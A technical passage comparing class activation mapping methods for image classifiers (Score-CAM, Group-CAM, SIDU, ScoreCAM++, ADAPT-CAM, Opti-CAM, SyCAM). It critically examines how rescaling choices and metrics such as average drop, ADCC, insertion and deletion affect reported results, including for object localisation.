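| Weight for "tiger cat" | Cat's channel | Dog's channel | Dog's weight relative to cat's |
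|---|---|---|---|
| Rise above the baseline | 6 | 4 | 0.67 |
| Softmax across channels | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Class probability | 0.95 | 0.0003 | 0.0004 |
| Softmax across channels, applied to class probabilities | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.39 |

The class probability gives the dog little weight because the dog is much better evidence for "boxer". The softmax across channels does not use the "boxer" score. It only magnifies the cat's two-point lead, so the two weights would be equal if the dog had also produced a "tiger cat" score of 8. The last row covers a network that already ends in a softmax, with software that adds another across channels. Class probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so no channel's weight can then be more than about 2.7 times another's, and the map moves closer to a plain sum of channels.

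One photograph can't separate these explanations, and without measurements the comparison doesn't show how often the class score produces the fault or how often a softmax fixes it. In another photograph, Score-CAM located both a bull mastiff (49.6% probability) and a tiger cat (0.2%), but Wang and colleagues show no map without the softmax for comparison. Cai's picture of a cat and a dog, in which ReST removed the dog from the cat's map, is similar evidence but also a single example. A proper test would use many photographs with two labelled objects and measure how much of each map falls on the right object.

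### Groups of channels

Later methods change different steps of the procedure. *Group-CAM* (Zhang, Rao and Yang, 2021) tests groups of channels instead of single ones. *SIDU* (Muddamsetty, Jahromi and Moeslund, 2020) turns each channel into a binary mask. ScoreCAM++, from *Reliable or Deceptive?* (Mitra, Sukul and colleagues, 2024), replaces min-max rescaling with the tanh function. ADAPT-CAM, from *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, goes back to using gradients but also rescales channels before weighting them.

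| Method | Rescaling before the weights | Filling for hidden parts | Final sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-CAM | Min-max for each channel | Mean colour | Raw channels |
| Group-CAM | Min-max for each group | Blurred image | Rescaled group maps |
| SIDU | Binary, then upsampled | Zeros in the input | Masks |
| ScoreCAM++ | tanh | Mean colour | Channels after tanh |
| ADAPT-CAM | Local contrast | None (no masking) | Raw channels |

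Group-CAM multiplies each channel by its Grad-CAM weight, splits the channels into 32 groups of neighbours, and adds up each group with a ReLU. It then sets everything up to the group's 70th percentile to zero, which leaves no more than 15 positions of a 7×7 grid, and applies min-max rescaling and upsampling. The resulting mask $H$ blends the image $X$ with a heavily blurred copy $\tilde{X}$:

$$X \circ H + \tilde{X} \circ (1-H)$$

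The shares of the input and its blurred copy add up to 1, so the blend is the same whether or not the mean was subtracted beforehand. Zhang and colleagues also wanted the blurred filling to avoid sharp boundaries around the visible region, because these can mislead the network. A group's weight is the class output for the blend minus the class output for the blurred copy. The final sum uses the rescaled group maps, so a group with very weak support for the class has the same peak as a strong one before weighting, and only its weight can reduce its contribution.

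Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on VGG-19 and the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using the same two kinds of ranking test as Jung and Oh. The insertion test restores the highest-ranked pixels of a blurred image step by step, and the deletion test blurs them in the original. For insertion, where higher is better, Group-CAM scored 56.8, Score-CAM 55.1 and Grad-CAM 53.5. For deletion, where lower is better, Group-CAM scored 12.3, Score-CAM 11.5 and Grad-CAM 13.3. They write that Group-CAM beat every method except XRAI at deletion, but in their reported figures XRAI came last, and Score-CAM and RISE, which uses random masks, both did better than Group-CAM.

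Group-CAM's clearest gain over Score-CAM is speed. It took 0.09 seconds per image, compared with 2.46 for Score-CAM and 0.03 for Grad-CAM. In a localisation test on COCO photographs, the highest point of the map fell inside a box around the right object in 57.5% of cases for Group-CAM, 56.7% for Grad-CAM and 51.0% for Score-CAM. Since Grad-CAM did nearly as well as Group-CAM, most of Group-CAM's lead over Score-CAM probably comes from the Grad-CAM weights it uses.

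These comparisons change too many steps at once to isolate the effect of grouping. An experiment that varies the number of groups isolates it better. With a single group, the masked image has no effect on the result, because rescaling cancels the only weight. The insertion score minus the deletion score was 50.51 with one group, 53.07 with four, 54.17 with 32 and 54.56 with 256. Together, weighting groups by their masked images and rescaling each group separately added about four points, almost all in the insertion test. That test starts from a blurred image, as does Group-CAM's weight calculation, so it may favour the method.

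### Binary masks

SIDU (short for "similarity difference and uniqueness") discards a channel's strength more thoroughly than Score-CAM. It converts each channel to zeros and ones, and only the later upsampling creates values in between. The interior of a visible region therefore keeps its full contrast, and pixels are half-masked only at the edges. Whether a nearly inactive channel counts depends on the cut-off for converting values to 0 or 1, which Muddamsetty and colleagues don't give.

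The weights also follow a different logic. One factor is large if the masked image gets nearly the same prediction as the original. The other is large if its prediction differs from those of the other masked images. With $P_i$ for the prediction under mask $i$ and $P$ for the original prediction, the weight is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert P-P_i \rVert}{2\sigma^2}\right) \cdot \sum_j \lVert P_i-P_j \rVert$$

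The second factor can give too much weight to the wrong region. Suppose the original class probability is 0.9, ten masks leave it unchanged, and an eleventh lowers it to 0.1. The sum is 0.8 for each of the ten and 8 for the eleventh. With $\sigma=0.5$, the ten masks each get a weight of 0.8 and the eleventh gets 1.6, so the region that lowered the class probability counts twice as much as any other. With $\sigma=0.25$, the eleventh mask's weight is only 0.013. The result depends heavily on $\sigma$, and the paper does not state its value.

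Muddamsetty and colleagues compared SIDU only with RISE. On 2,000 ImageNet images and ResNet-50, SIDU's insertion score was 0.658 and RISE's was 0.636, with deletion scores of 0.134 and 0.135. The gap was wider on retinal photographs that a network had sorted by image quality, with insertion scores of 0.879 and 0.752 and deletion scores of 0.478 and 0.596. Two ophthalmologists also compared unlabelled maps for 100 of these photographs. The first preferred SIDU for 84% and RISE for 2%, and the second preferred SIDU for 93% and RISE for 5%. These results support masks made from channels over random ones, although the two methods also weight their masks differently. They don't show whether binary masks are better than Score-CAM's. The ophthalmologists judged whether a map matched their own examination, which is closer to a test of localisation than of faithfulness.

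### tanh in place of min-max rescaling

ScoreCAM++ solves the problem of nearly inactive channels by rescaling with tanh, which leaves small values almost unchanged and brings large ones close to 1. The mask peaks at about 1 for a channel that peaks at 10, but at only about 0.01 for one that peaks at 0.01. With the weaker mask, the network receives an almost uniform image. Tanh also gives constant channels a defined mask.

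For strong channels, tanh moves middle values much closer to the peak than min-max rescaling does, so the mask covers more of the image. If a channel has the values 0, 1 and 10, min-max rescaling gives 0, 0.1 and 1, while tanh gives 0, 0.76 and 1. This is the opposite of the effect Mitra and colleagues describe, in which tanh acts as a gate that suppresses low values and sharpens the contrast with high ones.

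With tanh, the masks also depend on the arbitrary scale of a layer's activations. In a ReLU network, one could multiply a layer's channels by 10 and divide the next layer's weights by 10 without changing any output. Min-max masks would stay the same, but tanh would turn soft masks into nearly binary ones. Negative values, which occur in transformers, invert colors as in a photographic negative. For example, a mask value of −0.5 turns the red value of 0.8 into about 0.33.

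Mitra and colleagues evaluated ScoreCAM++ mainly by average drop. On 2,000 ImageNet images, its average drop was 4.17% with ResNet-18 and 7.28% with VGG-19, compared with 8.48% and 12.75% for Score-CAM. With a vision transformer, the figures were 6.52% for ScoreCAM++ and 19.31% for Score-CAM.

ScoreCAM++ uses tanh twice, in the masks that determine the weights and on the channels in the final sum. In an experiment on VGG-19, using tanh only in the masks gave an average drop of 9.76%, and using it in the sum as well lowered the drop to 4.28%. The share of images whose class probability rose under the mask increased from 28.07% to 43.13%. (The full method's drop on VGG-19 was 7.28% in the main comparison, so figures from the two tests are not directly comparable.) Using tanh in the sum changes only the map, not the weights. It probably brightens the map's weaker parts, as in the example with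 1 and 10, and brighter masks tend to have lower drops, as with ReST.

Mitra and colleagues answer this kind of objection by pointing out that Augmented Grad-CAM++ highlights larger regions than ScoreCAM++ and still scores badly. That shows size alone isn't enough, but it doesn't rule out that ScoreCAM++ gains from brightness. They also removed the highlighted parts and measured the fall in the class score, where a larger fall is better. ScoreCAM++ led with 9.65, followed by Augmented Grad-CAM++ with 9.08, while Score-CAM had 7.89. A larger highlight removes more of the image, so this test doesn't show whether ScoreCAM++ gains from brightness either. Comparing masks with the same total brightness would help.

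### Local contrast and channel selection

ADAPT-CAM never masks the image. It compares each value in a channel with the mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ of the values around it:

$$C = \frac{|A - m|}{s + 0.0001}$$

At each position, the method multiplies this contrast by the positive part of the gradient and by a factor that shrinks when the gradient is unstable. It then adds these products over all positions to get the channel's provisional weight. The contrast is used only to compute the weights, so the final sum still uses the raw channels, as in Score-CAM.

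Local contrast also removes most of the difference in strength between channels. For a single active position in a 3×3 window, a peak of 0.01 gives a contrast only about 3% lower than a peak of 10. A constant channel gets a contrast of 0 and drops out, whereas min-max rescaling gives no sensible result for it. But the formula uses the absolute difference, so an inactive position surrounded by active ones also counts as high contrast and can raise the channel's weight.

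The method then ranks the channels and reduces their weights progressively down the ranking. It sets the rate of reduction for each image from the point where the cumulative weight starts to level off. On ResNet-50 that point was at rank 219 of 2,048 on average, and the channel just after it keeps about 37% of its provisional weight. The window for local contrast also varies in size by image, averaging about five of the grid's seven positions across on ResNet-50 and six on DenseNet-121, so it usually covers most of the grid.

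On 500 ImageNet images with ResNet-50, ADAPT-CAM's average drop was 19.1%, while Score-CAM's was 48.9%. ADAPT-CAM also had the better deletion score, 0.084 against 0.116. Its insertion score was 0.530 and Score-CAM's was 0.523, with standard errors of 0.012 and 0.013, so that difference could be due to chance.

At the layer before global average pooling, the gradient is constant within each channel, so Grad-CAM and XGradCAM should produce the same map. Mitra and colleagues' ResNet-18 results fit this, with average drops of 9.77% and 9.75%. But *One Size Doesn't Fit All* reports drops of 54.1% and 64.9% for the two methods on ResNet-50. The channels may have come from an earlier point in the network's last block, or the methods may have run with different settings. Either could also have affected Score-CAM's result.

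A further experiment, on DenseNet-121 and 250 images, changed one component at a time. The full method had an average drop of 10.9%. The drop rose to 18.5% without local contrast, 16.2% without channel selection, and 17.5% without the correction for unstable gradients. With fixed windows of three and seven positions, it was 16.3% and 15.6%, which gives some support to choosing the window per image. Every variant still had a much lower drop than Score-CAM (41.8%) and Grad-CAM (52.8%) had on the same network in the main test. No single component accounts for this gap, and the difference between the image samples is probably too small to explain it.

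## Opti-CAM, Fake-CAM and the tests that multiply a mask with the image

Many of the results so far use average drop, the relative fall in class probability after masking, which Chattopadhyay and colleagues introduced with Grad-CAM++. The results for ReST and ScoreCAM++ suggested that a mask can do well on this test just by being bright. Rescaling affects brightness, so it can change a method's score even when the map highlights the same places.

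### Tests that use values and tests that use ranks

Let $y_i$ be the class probability for image $i$, and $o_i$ the probability for the same image multiplied by its mask. Over $N$ images, average drop (AD) and average increase (AI) are

$$\text{AD} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_i \frac{\max(0,\; y_i - o_i)}{y_i} \qquad\qquad \text{AI} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[o_i > y_i]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A good mask should have a low average drop and a high average increase. Torres Figueroa (2024), in *Learning Discriminative Representations to Interpret Image Recognition Models*, gives an example in which the probability is 0.8756 for the full image and 0.7442 for the masked one. The drop is 0.1314/0.8756, or 15.0%, and the image adds nothing to the average increase.

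The ratio makes sense only if $y$ and $o$ are probabilities, though papers often call them "scores". Class scores have no natural zero. A fall from 10 to 8 is a drop of 20%, but if every class score were 10 higher, the same fall would be from 20 to 18, a drop of only 10%.

Insertion and deletion instead restore or remove pixels step by step, starting with those that have the highest mask values. *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* (2022) explains that if the highlighted areas are relevant, the probability should rise quickly as they are restored and fall quickly as they are removed. A good map therefore has a high insertion score and a low deletion score.

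Average drop and average increase depend on the mask's values, while insertion and deletion depend only on their order. For example, replacing every mask value $m$ with $0.5+0.5m$ keeps the pixels in the same order, so the insertion and deletion scores do not change. But it raises the lowest possible value to 0.5, so the mask hides much less of the image and the average drop usually improves.

For example, suppose a network has two classes whose scores differ by $4h$, where $h$ is the share of the object's contrast that the mask leaves. The full image has $h=1$, so its class probability is 0.982. A mask that highlights only the background is 0 on the object.

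| Mask | Value on the object | Class probability | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| $m$ | 0 | 0.500 | 49% |
| $0.5+0.5m$ | 0.5 | 0.881 | 10% |
| $0.9+0.1m$ | 0.9 | 0.973 | 0.9% |

All three masks rank the background above the object, which is the wrong order for this network, yet the drop almost disappears. The same rescaling works for any map $m$, even a random one. As $t$ approaches 0, the mask $1-t+tm$ approaches 1 everywhere and the drop approaches 0, but the ranking of the pixels stays the same. Brightening the mask can still increase the drop for a particular image. If the background contains an object of a competing class, darkening it may raise the probability of the target class, and brightening it reverses that gain by making the object visible again.

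Min-max rescaling can make this change. In the earlier toy map [[4,−4],[−4,0]], the lowest and highest values are equally far from zero, so wherever the raw value is not negative, min-max rescaling gives $0.5+0.5m$ where max rescaling gives $m$. The empty position, with a raw value of 0, goes from hidden to half visible. Two teams could therefore use the same channel weights and report different average drops because only one removed negative values first.

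### Fake-CAM

In *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021) built Fake-CAM, a deliberately useless method, to expose this weakness. It gives each channel a grid of weights instead of a single weight. With $K$ channels, each weight is $1/K$, except at the top left, where it is 0. They describe the result as a map that is 1 everywhere except in that corner. Multiplying these weights by the channels would give the average of the channels, not a map of 1s, so Fake-CAM presumably leaves the channel values out. The zero in the corner also keeps min-max rescaling from failing, as it would on a uniform map.

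Poppi and colleagues tested Fake-CAM and several real methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images:

| Method | VGG-16: AD | AI | Insertion | Deletion | ResNet-50: AD | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM | 0.15 | 45.51 | 35.70 | 32.87 | 0.38 | 47.54 |
| Grad-CAM | 66.42 | 5.92 | 19.56 | 11.12 | 32.99 | 24.27 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 32.88 | 20.10 | 36.60 | 8.82 | 12.82 | 40.63 |
| Score-CAM | 26.13 | 24.75 | 47.00 | 9.52 | 8.61 | 46.00 |

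Fake-CAM's average drop is almost zero because the network receives almost the original image. Its average increase is close to 50% because the mask changes the class probability slightly, with a rise about as likely as a fall, and average increase counts every rise equally, however small.

Poppi and colleagues write that Fake-CAM beat the real methods on both average drop and average increase for all six networks they tested. Their figures confirm this for average drop, but Score-CAM did better on average increase for ResNet-101 (47.93% against 43.98%) and ResNeXt-101 (47.70% against 42.43%).

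The deletion test clearly showed that Fake-CAM is a poor explanation, but the insertion test did not. On VGG-16, Fake-CAM scored 35.70 on insertion, better than Grad-CAM's 19.56. All but one of Fake-CAM's values are tied, so its ranking of pixels depends on how the software breaks ties. A ranking with no information about the image should not beat a real explanation, so this result casts doubt on either the Grad-CAM maps in this experiment or the insertion test.

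### ADCC as a replacement

To penalise Fake-CAM, Poppi and colleagues combined average drop with two other measures. Coherency compares the map for the original image with the map for the masked image. It is the correlation between the two, shifted from the range −1 to 1 into the range 0 to 1. Complexity is the sum of the mask's values, which their results express as a percentage of the largest possible sum. Average DCC, or ADCC, is the harmonic mean of the three, with complexity and drop reversed so that higher is always better:

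$$\text{ADCC} = 3\left(\frac{1}{\text{Coherency}} + \frac{1}{1-\text{Complexity}} + \frac{1}{1-\text{AD}}\right)^{-1}$$

On VGG-16, Score-CAM had a coherency of 93.83%, a complexity of 20.27% and an average drop of 26.13%, for an ADCC of 81.66. ADCC is the harmonic mean of coherency, 100% minus complexity, and 100% minus average drop, so it is low if any one of these is very low. Fake-CAM had perfect coherency and almost no drop, but its ADCC was 0.01 because its complexity was 100.00%.

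Less extreme tricks would still work. Suppose a map has one corner pixel at 1, another at 0 and every other pixel at 0.5. Neither max nor min-max rescaling changes it. Its complexity is 50%, and its coherency is 100% because it is the same for every image. If halving the contrast did not lower the network's probability, the map's ADCC would be 75. Its ADCC would exceed Grad-CAM's 53.52 on VGG-16 as long as its average drop stayed below about 62%.

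Brightening a real map could also raise its ADCC, although the metric limits the benefit. Changing Grad-CAM's VGG-16 masks from $m$ to $0.5+0.5m$ would raise their complexity from 15.65% to 57.83%. With unchanged coherency, their ADCC would still rise if the average drop fell from 66.42% to less than about 44%. The same change would lower Score-CAM's ADCC to at most 66.5.

ADCC also depends on giving its three parts equal weight. On ResNeXt-50, Grad-CAM had an average drop of 28.06% and Score-CAM only 7.20%. Grad-CAM still had the higher ADCC, 76.09 against 75.38, because its masks were much darker. A dark mask is good if the network used a small part of the image, but if the network used nearly all of it, the mask should cover a large area.

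*Canonical Saliency Maps* (2021), which explains face-recognition networks, notes that ordinary masks would leave the image nearly unchanged and therefore score well. It instead hides the highlighted parts and treats a larger drop as better. But this test also rewards bright masks, because inverting a mask of 1s hides the whole image, which should produce close to the largest possible drop.

Researchers know about the problem, but the older measures remain in use. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) states that a map of 1s gets the best average drop and gives this as a reason for using ADCC. *JAFAR* (2025), which presents a method for enlarging feature maps, evaluates masks with average drop, average increase and average gain.

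### Opti-CAM

Average gain comes from Zhang, Torres and colleagues (2023), in *Opti-CAM*, who also turned the masking test into a way of finding channel weights. Their method gives each channel an adjustable number and applies a softmax to the whole list $u$, so that the weights are positive and add up to 1. The raw map is

$$M(u) = \sum_k \mathrm{softmax}(u)_k \, A_k$$

For every image, the method then searches for the list that gives the masked image the highest class score:

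$$u^* = \arg\max_u \; S_c\Big(X \circ n\big(\mathrm{up}(M(u))\big)\Big)$$

Here $\mathrm{up}$ enlarges the map to the size of the image and $n$ rescales it. At each step, the method builds a mask from the current weights, multiplies the image $X$ by it, runs the network on the result and adjusts $u$ to raise the class score, while keeping the network fixed.

Unlike Score-CAM, which tests each channel separately, Opti-CAM tests the combined mask, so it can keep two parts of an object visible if the network needs them together.

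Rescaling is part of the objective, so it affects the weights as well as the final picture. Zhang and colleagues use the same symbol $n$ for Score-CAM's min-max rescaling, which suggests that Opti-CAM uses min-max too. If the channels contain no negative values, neither does the combined map, and the choice between min-max and max rescaling matters only if the map's smallest value is well above 0.

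Min-max rescaling can make the search for channel weights unstable when the map has no empty position. Suppose two channels have the values (4,0) and (0,2). Weights of 0.34 and 0.66 give the map (1.36, 1.32), which min-max rescaling turns into (1,0). Weights of 0.33 and 0.67 give (1.32, 1.34), which becomes (0,1). Changing each weight by 0.01 therefore swaps the visible and hidden halves of the image. Max rescaling gives about (1, 0.97) and (0.99, 1), so the mask barely changes. Real maps usually have an empty position, which prevents such a jump.

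The mask needs some form of rescaling, because strongly active channels could otherwise produce values far above 1 and exaggerate the image's contrast. But rescaling limits only the mask's peak value, not its total brightness, and the objective doesn't penalize brightness either, so anything that doesn't lower the class score can stay visible.

The weights are also hard to interpret. ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels but only 49 positions, so infinitely many sets of weights give exactly the same map, and the search ends with one of them. A high weight for a channel doesn't show that the network needed it, because another set with a lower weight for that channel would produce the same mask and class score.

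### Average gain and Opti-CAM's results

Average increase counts every rise equally, which is why Fake-CAM gets almost 50%. Average gain (AG) measures the size of the rise instead. Torres Figueroa, one of Opti-CAM's developers, defines it as

$$\text{AG} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_i \frac{\max(0,\; o_i - y_i)}{1-y_i}$$

The denominator is the largest rise possible for that image, so the result cannot exceed 100%. In the talk *Visual interpretability*, Sicre (2023), another of the developers, divides by $y_i$ instead. The two versions can give very different results. A rise from 0.01 to 0.50 is a gain of 49% in the first version and 4,900% in the second, while a rise from 0.98 to 0.99 is 50% in the first and about 1% in the second.

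Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on the ImageNet validation set. These are the results for ResNet-50:

| Method | AD | AG | AI | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM | 0.8 | 1.6 | 46.0 | 50.7 | 28.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 12.2 | 17.6 | 44.4 | 66.3 | 14.7 |
| Score-CAM | 8.6 | 26.6 | 56.7 | 65.7 | 16.3 |
| Extremal perturbations | 38.1 | 9.5 | 22.5 | 70.7 | 15.0 |
| Opti-CAM | 1.5 | 68.8 | 92.8 | 62.0 | 19.7 |

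On average gain, Opti-CAM scores far above the other real methods, and Fake-CAM scores well below them. Opti-CAM's masks raised the class probability in 92.8% of images, so the method does more than leave the image bright. It also had the lowest average drop of any real method on all four networks compared, including two vision transformers, although Fake-CAM's was lower on each.

This success is hard to count as independent evidence. Opti-CAM searches for the mask that most increases the class score, and the three measures then test whether the mask preserves or increases the class probability. Sicre acknowledges that the measures are aligned with the objective. On insertion and deletion, which are not part of the objective, Opti-CAM did worst of the real methods on ResNet-50. On VGG-16, it had a worse insertion score than Grad-CAM (59.2 against 64.1) but a slightly better deletion score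 (11.0 against 11.6).

Zhang and colleagues respond that insertion and deletion favour small, compact maps. Sicre adds that these tests use images unlike the network's training images. Both objections are reasonable, but the second also applies to images multiplied by a mask.

Average drops from different papers aren't comparable either. For Grad-CAM on VGG-16 and the ImageNet validation set, Poppi and colleagues report 66.42% and Zhang and colleagues report 14.2%. For Score-CAM, the figures are 26.13% and 13.5%. Differences in rescaling, in the choice of layer, or in the stage at which the software multiplies the image by the mask could contribute. Such differences may entirely explain why a new method beats a figure copied from another paper.

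Opti-CAM is also slow. Torres Figueroa lists a running time of 16.05 seconds on the transformer ViT-B, compared with 0.14 for Grad-CAM and 23.69 for Score-CAM.

### What a preserved prediction shows

If a masked image keeps its class probability, the visible part is enough for the network to recognise the class when the mask has dimmed the rest. This does not mean that the visible part produced the original prediction.

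Redundant evidence is the simplest counterexample. If an image contains two dogs and either is enough for the class "dog", a mask that shows only the left one causes no drop in the class score, and neither does a mask that shows only the right one. Both masks pass the test perfectly, but a viewer who sees only one of them can't tell that the other dog was also enough.

A mask can also highlight parts of the image that the network never used. Opti-CAM's maps were among the worst for the VGG that does not use the bottom of the image. That network's class score is the same whether the mask leaves the unused rows bright or dark, so average drop, average increase and average gain cannot detect the error, and Opti-CAM's objective does not penalize it. Insertion can detect it to some degree, because restoring useless pixels early delays the rise in probability.

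The mask may also create new evidence, because its edges and changes in contrast are part of the image the network receives. When Opti-CAM raises the class probability well above its original value, it may have hidden a distracting background, or its search may have found a pattern of light and dark that raises the probability for this particular network. Sicre compares Opti-CAM's search to the way researchers make adversarial examples, which are images altered to change a network's output. Opti-CAM can only mix existing channels, which keeps its masks smooth but doesn't rule out such effects.

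Zhang and colleagues tested how much the prediction depends on the object by using human-drawn boxes around objects as masks. On VGG-16, the average drop was 67.2% when only the inside of the box was visible and 44.0% when only the outside was visible, so the background alone preserved more of the class probability than the object did. When they cut Opti-CAM's masks along the same boxes, the average drop was 62.5% for the part inside and 34.8% for the part outside.

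They conclude that the network uses context, so a map that covers the object well isn't necessarily a good explanation. This is plausible, but the experiment is weaker evidence for it than it appears, because the inside and outside of a box cover different amounts of the image, and cutting along the box adds sharp, unnatural edges. A fairer comparison would keep equal areas visible and soften the edges.

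### Keeping the fewest channels

An earlier method, introduced in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019), fixes the visible area. It searches for the mask of that area that gives the highest class score, with the hidden parts blurred. It repeats the search for areas from 5% to 80% of the image and chooses the smallest area that keeps the class score at or above its original value. To enforce the area, it sorts the mask's values and penalises any difference from a list of zeros followed by the required number of ones. This penalty also pushes the mask towards pure black and white, so the search can't raise the score by brightening the mask.

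Fong and colleagues found in earlier work that searching for the perturbations with the largest effect usually leads to unnatural ones that trigger adversarial effects, so they allow only masks with a minimum smoothness. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, Fong's method had the highest average drop on ResNet-50, 38.1%, but also the best insertion score, 70.7. Average drop penalises methods designed to hide as much of the image as possible.

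Fong and colleagues also applied the idea to channels. They multiplied each of the 528 channels in a middle layer of GoogLeNet by a number between 0 and 1, ran the rest of the network on the result and searched for the smallest set of channels that keeps the class score at its original level. In one example, 25 channels were enough. Their map is the sum of the multiplied channels, which is CAM's formula with weights close to 0 or 1.

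This search selects channels inside the network, so it needs no enlargement or rescaling before the network processes the result. Rescaling affects only the display. The weights also have a clearer meaning than Opti-CAM's, because the head reaches at least the original class score with these channels alone.

The smallest sufficient set can leave out channels that supported the class. Suppose four channels contribute 5, 3, 2 and −4 to a class score of 6. The first two add up to 8, which is enough, so the search drops the other two. Both get the weight 0, so the viewer cannot tell that the third raised the score and the fourth lowered it. The first two get equal weights despite their unequal contributions. The map shows where the selected channels are active, but not how much each position contributed.

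### Formulas fitted to a measure

*Metric-Guided Synthesis for Class Activation Mapping* (Luque-Cerpa, Polgreen and colleagues, 2025) introduces SyCAM, which searches for a formula that suits a whole dataset and any chosen measure, whereas Opti-CAM searches for weights that suit one image. SyCAM builds its formulas from the channel weights of Grad-CAM, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM, and from versions of Grad-CAM's weights that keep only the highest 5, 10, 20 or 50. It combines these by addition, multiplication and ReLU, trying short formulas first and then longer ones. To save time, it discards any formula that scores the same as an earlier one on a small sample, and tests the rest on increasingly large sets of images.

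Luque-Cerpa and colleagues first ran the search with average drop as the target, on VGG-16 and 2,510 PASCAL images. When only gradients were available, the best formula applied a ReLU to Grad-CAM's channel weights, which they identify with Grad-CAM++. This lowered the average drop from 30.38% to 20.49%. With all building blocks available, the best formula added Score-CAM's weights to Ablation-CAM's and reached 15.63%, compared with 16.17% for Score-CAM alone.

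The gradient result shows that average drop rewards explanations that omit evidence against the class. Removing negative channel weights removes this evidence and improves the score by ten percentage points.

Other targets led to other formulas. The next experiments used ten ImageNet classes and modified insertion and deletion tests, where higher scores are better on both. On VGG-16, Score-CAM's weights were best for insertion, and a mixture of all three methods was best for deletion. On ResNet-50, the best insertion formula multiplied Grad-CAM's top 50 weights by Score-CAM's when the test had 10 steps, but was plain Grad-CAM when it had 30. If the best explanation changes while the network and images stay the same, the score depends partly on the test.

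The improvements were also small. For deletion with 10 steps on VGG-16, SyCAM scored 0.1883 and Ablation-CAM 0.1836. The search selected its formulas on the same images used to compute these scores, so part of such a lead may come from trying many candidates.

The last experiment used 2,913 chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients and a ResNet-50 trained to recognise the disease. The target was the share of the map's total value that fell inside the infected areas marked in the dataset. The best formula raised Grad-CAM's weights to the fifth power, so a channel with twice the weight of another counted 32 times as much. This increased the share from 15.67% to 16.10%.

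Luque-Cerpa and colleagues describe this as a way to build expert knowledge into the maps, but note that using such a target assumes the network relies on the marked areas. That assumption is risky in medicine. In one of their X-rays, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ gave high values to a region outside the patient's body, while SyCAM's map concentrated on the infected area. If the network had relied on that outside region, a doctor looking at SyCAM's map would have missed the fault, even though that map had the better score.

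## Four ways of rescaling compared on object localisation

Most comparisons of explanation methods change the channel weights and the rescaling together, so they can't show how much each contributes. Jeesoo Kim and colleagues, who reported the very low minimums in raw maps mentioned earlier, isolated the effect of rescaling. They rescaled the same raw maps from trained classifiers in four ways and measured how well each version located objects.

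### From a map to a box

The task is weakly supervised object localisation, in which a classifier learns from image labels without object locations. Its map is then used to draw a box around the object. The box is the tightest one that contains every position whose rescaled value reaches a threshold $\tau$. The usual score for a box is intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover.

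Kim and colleagues used two measures from Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*. The first, MaxBoxAccV2, starts from the share of images whose box reaches an IoU of at least $\delta$:

$$\text{BoxAcc}(\tau,\delta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \mathbf{1}\big[\text{IoU}(\text{box}_n(\tau),\, B_n) \geq \delta\big]$$

Here $B_n$ is the true box in image $n$. If the threshold leaves several pieces, each gets a box, and the one that overlaps $B_n$ most is used. MaxBoxAccV2 is the highest share that any threshold achieves at each $\delta$, averaged over $\delta$ = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7.

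The second measure, PxAP (pixel average precision), needs exact outlines of the objects. At each threshold, precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie on an object, and recall is the share of object pixels that the map highlights. PxAP is the area under the curve of precision against recall:

$$\text{PxAP} = \sum_l \text{Prec}(\tau_l)\,\big(\text{Rec}(\tau_l) - \text{Rec}(\tau_{l-1})\big)$$

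Rescaling matters here because both measures apply each threshold to many images at once. All four rescalings subtract one number from a map and divide by another, so they don't change how the map ranks positions by value. If each image had its own best threshold, all four would give essentially the same boxes. With a shared threshold, the result depends on whether a value such as 0.3 marks the edge of the object in every image or falls in the middle of the background in some.

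### Four rules for placing the cut

Let $F$ be the raw map and $P_p$ its $p$-th percentile, the value below which $p$ per cent of the map's values lie. Each threshold on the rescaled map corresponds to a cut in the raw map:

| Rescaling | Formula | Cut in the raw map |
|---|---|---|
| Min-max | $(F - F_{\min})/(F_{\max} - F_{\min})$ | $F_{\min} + \tau(F_{\max} - F_{\min})$ |
| Max | $F/F_{\max}$ | $\tau F_{\max}$ |
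| PaS | $(F - F_{\min})/(P_{90} - F_{\min})$ | $F_{\min} + \tau(P_{90} - F_{\min})$ |
| IVR | $(F - P_p)/(F_{\max} - P_p)$ | $P_p + \tau(F_{\max} - P_p)$ |

Max rescaling here is the milder version, which leaves negative values in place.

*Rethinking Class Activation Mapping for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Bae, Noh and Kim) introduced PaS (percentile as a standard for thresholding), which replaces the maximum with a high percentile because a few very high values can push the rest of the object below the threshold. Kim and colleagues' own proposal, IVR (inferior value removal), replaces the minimum with a percentile so that a few very low values no longer shift the whole map.

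Suppose a raw map has 100 positions. Eight cover the most distinctive part of an object and have the value 0.4, and 22 cover the rest of the object and have the value 0.2. The other 70 are background, of which 69 are 0 and one is −0.1. A second map is identical except that the −0.1 is replaced by −1.6.

| Rescaling | Minimum −0.1: peak | Rest of object | Background | Minimum −1.6: peak | Rest of object | Background |
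|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Max | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| PaS | 1.67 | 1 | 0.33 | 1.11 | 1 | 0.89 |
| IVR ($p$ = 25) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

With min-max rescaling and a threshold of 0.5, the box fits the object in the first image. In the second, the background also passes the threshold, so the box covers nearly the whole image. A threshold of 0.85 would correct the second box but shrink the first to the object's peak. No single threshold works for both images, although their maps differ at only one position.

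PaS raises the background even further. A threshold of 0.95 happens to work for both maps because the 90th percentile falls on the object. If the object covered less than a tenth of the image, the percentile would fall on the background, which would get the value 1.

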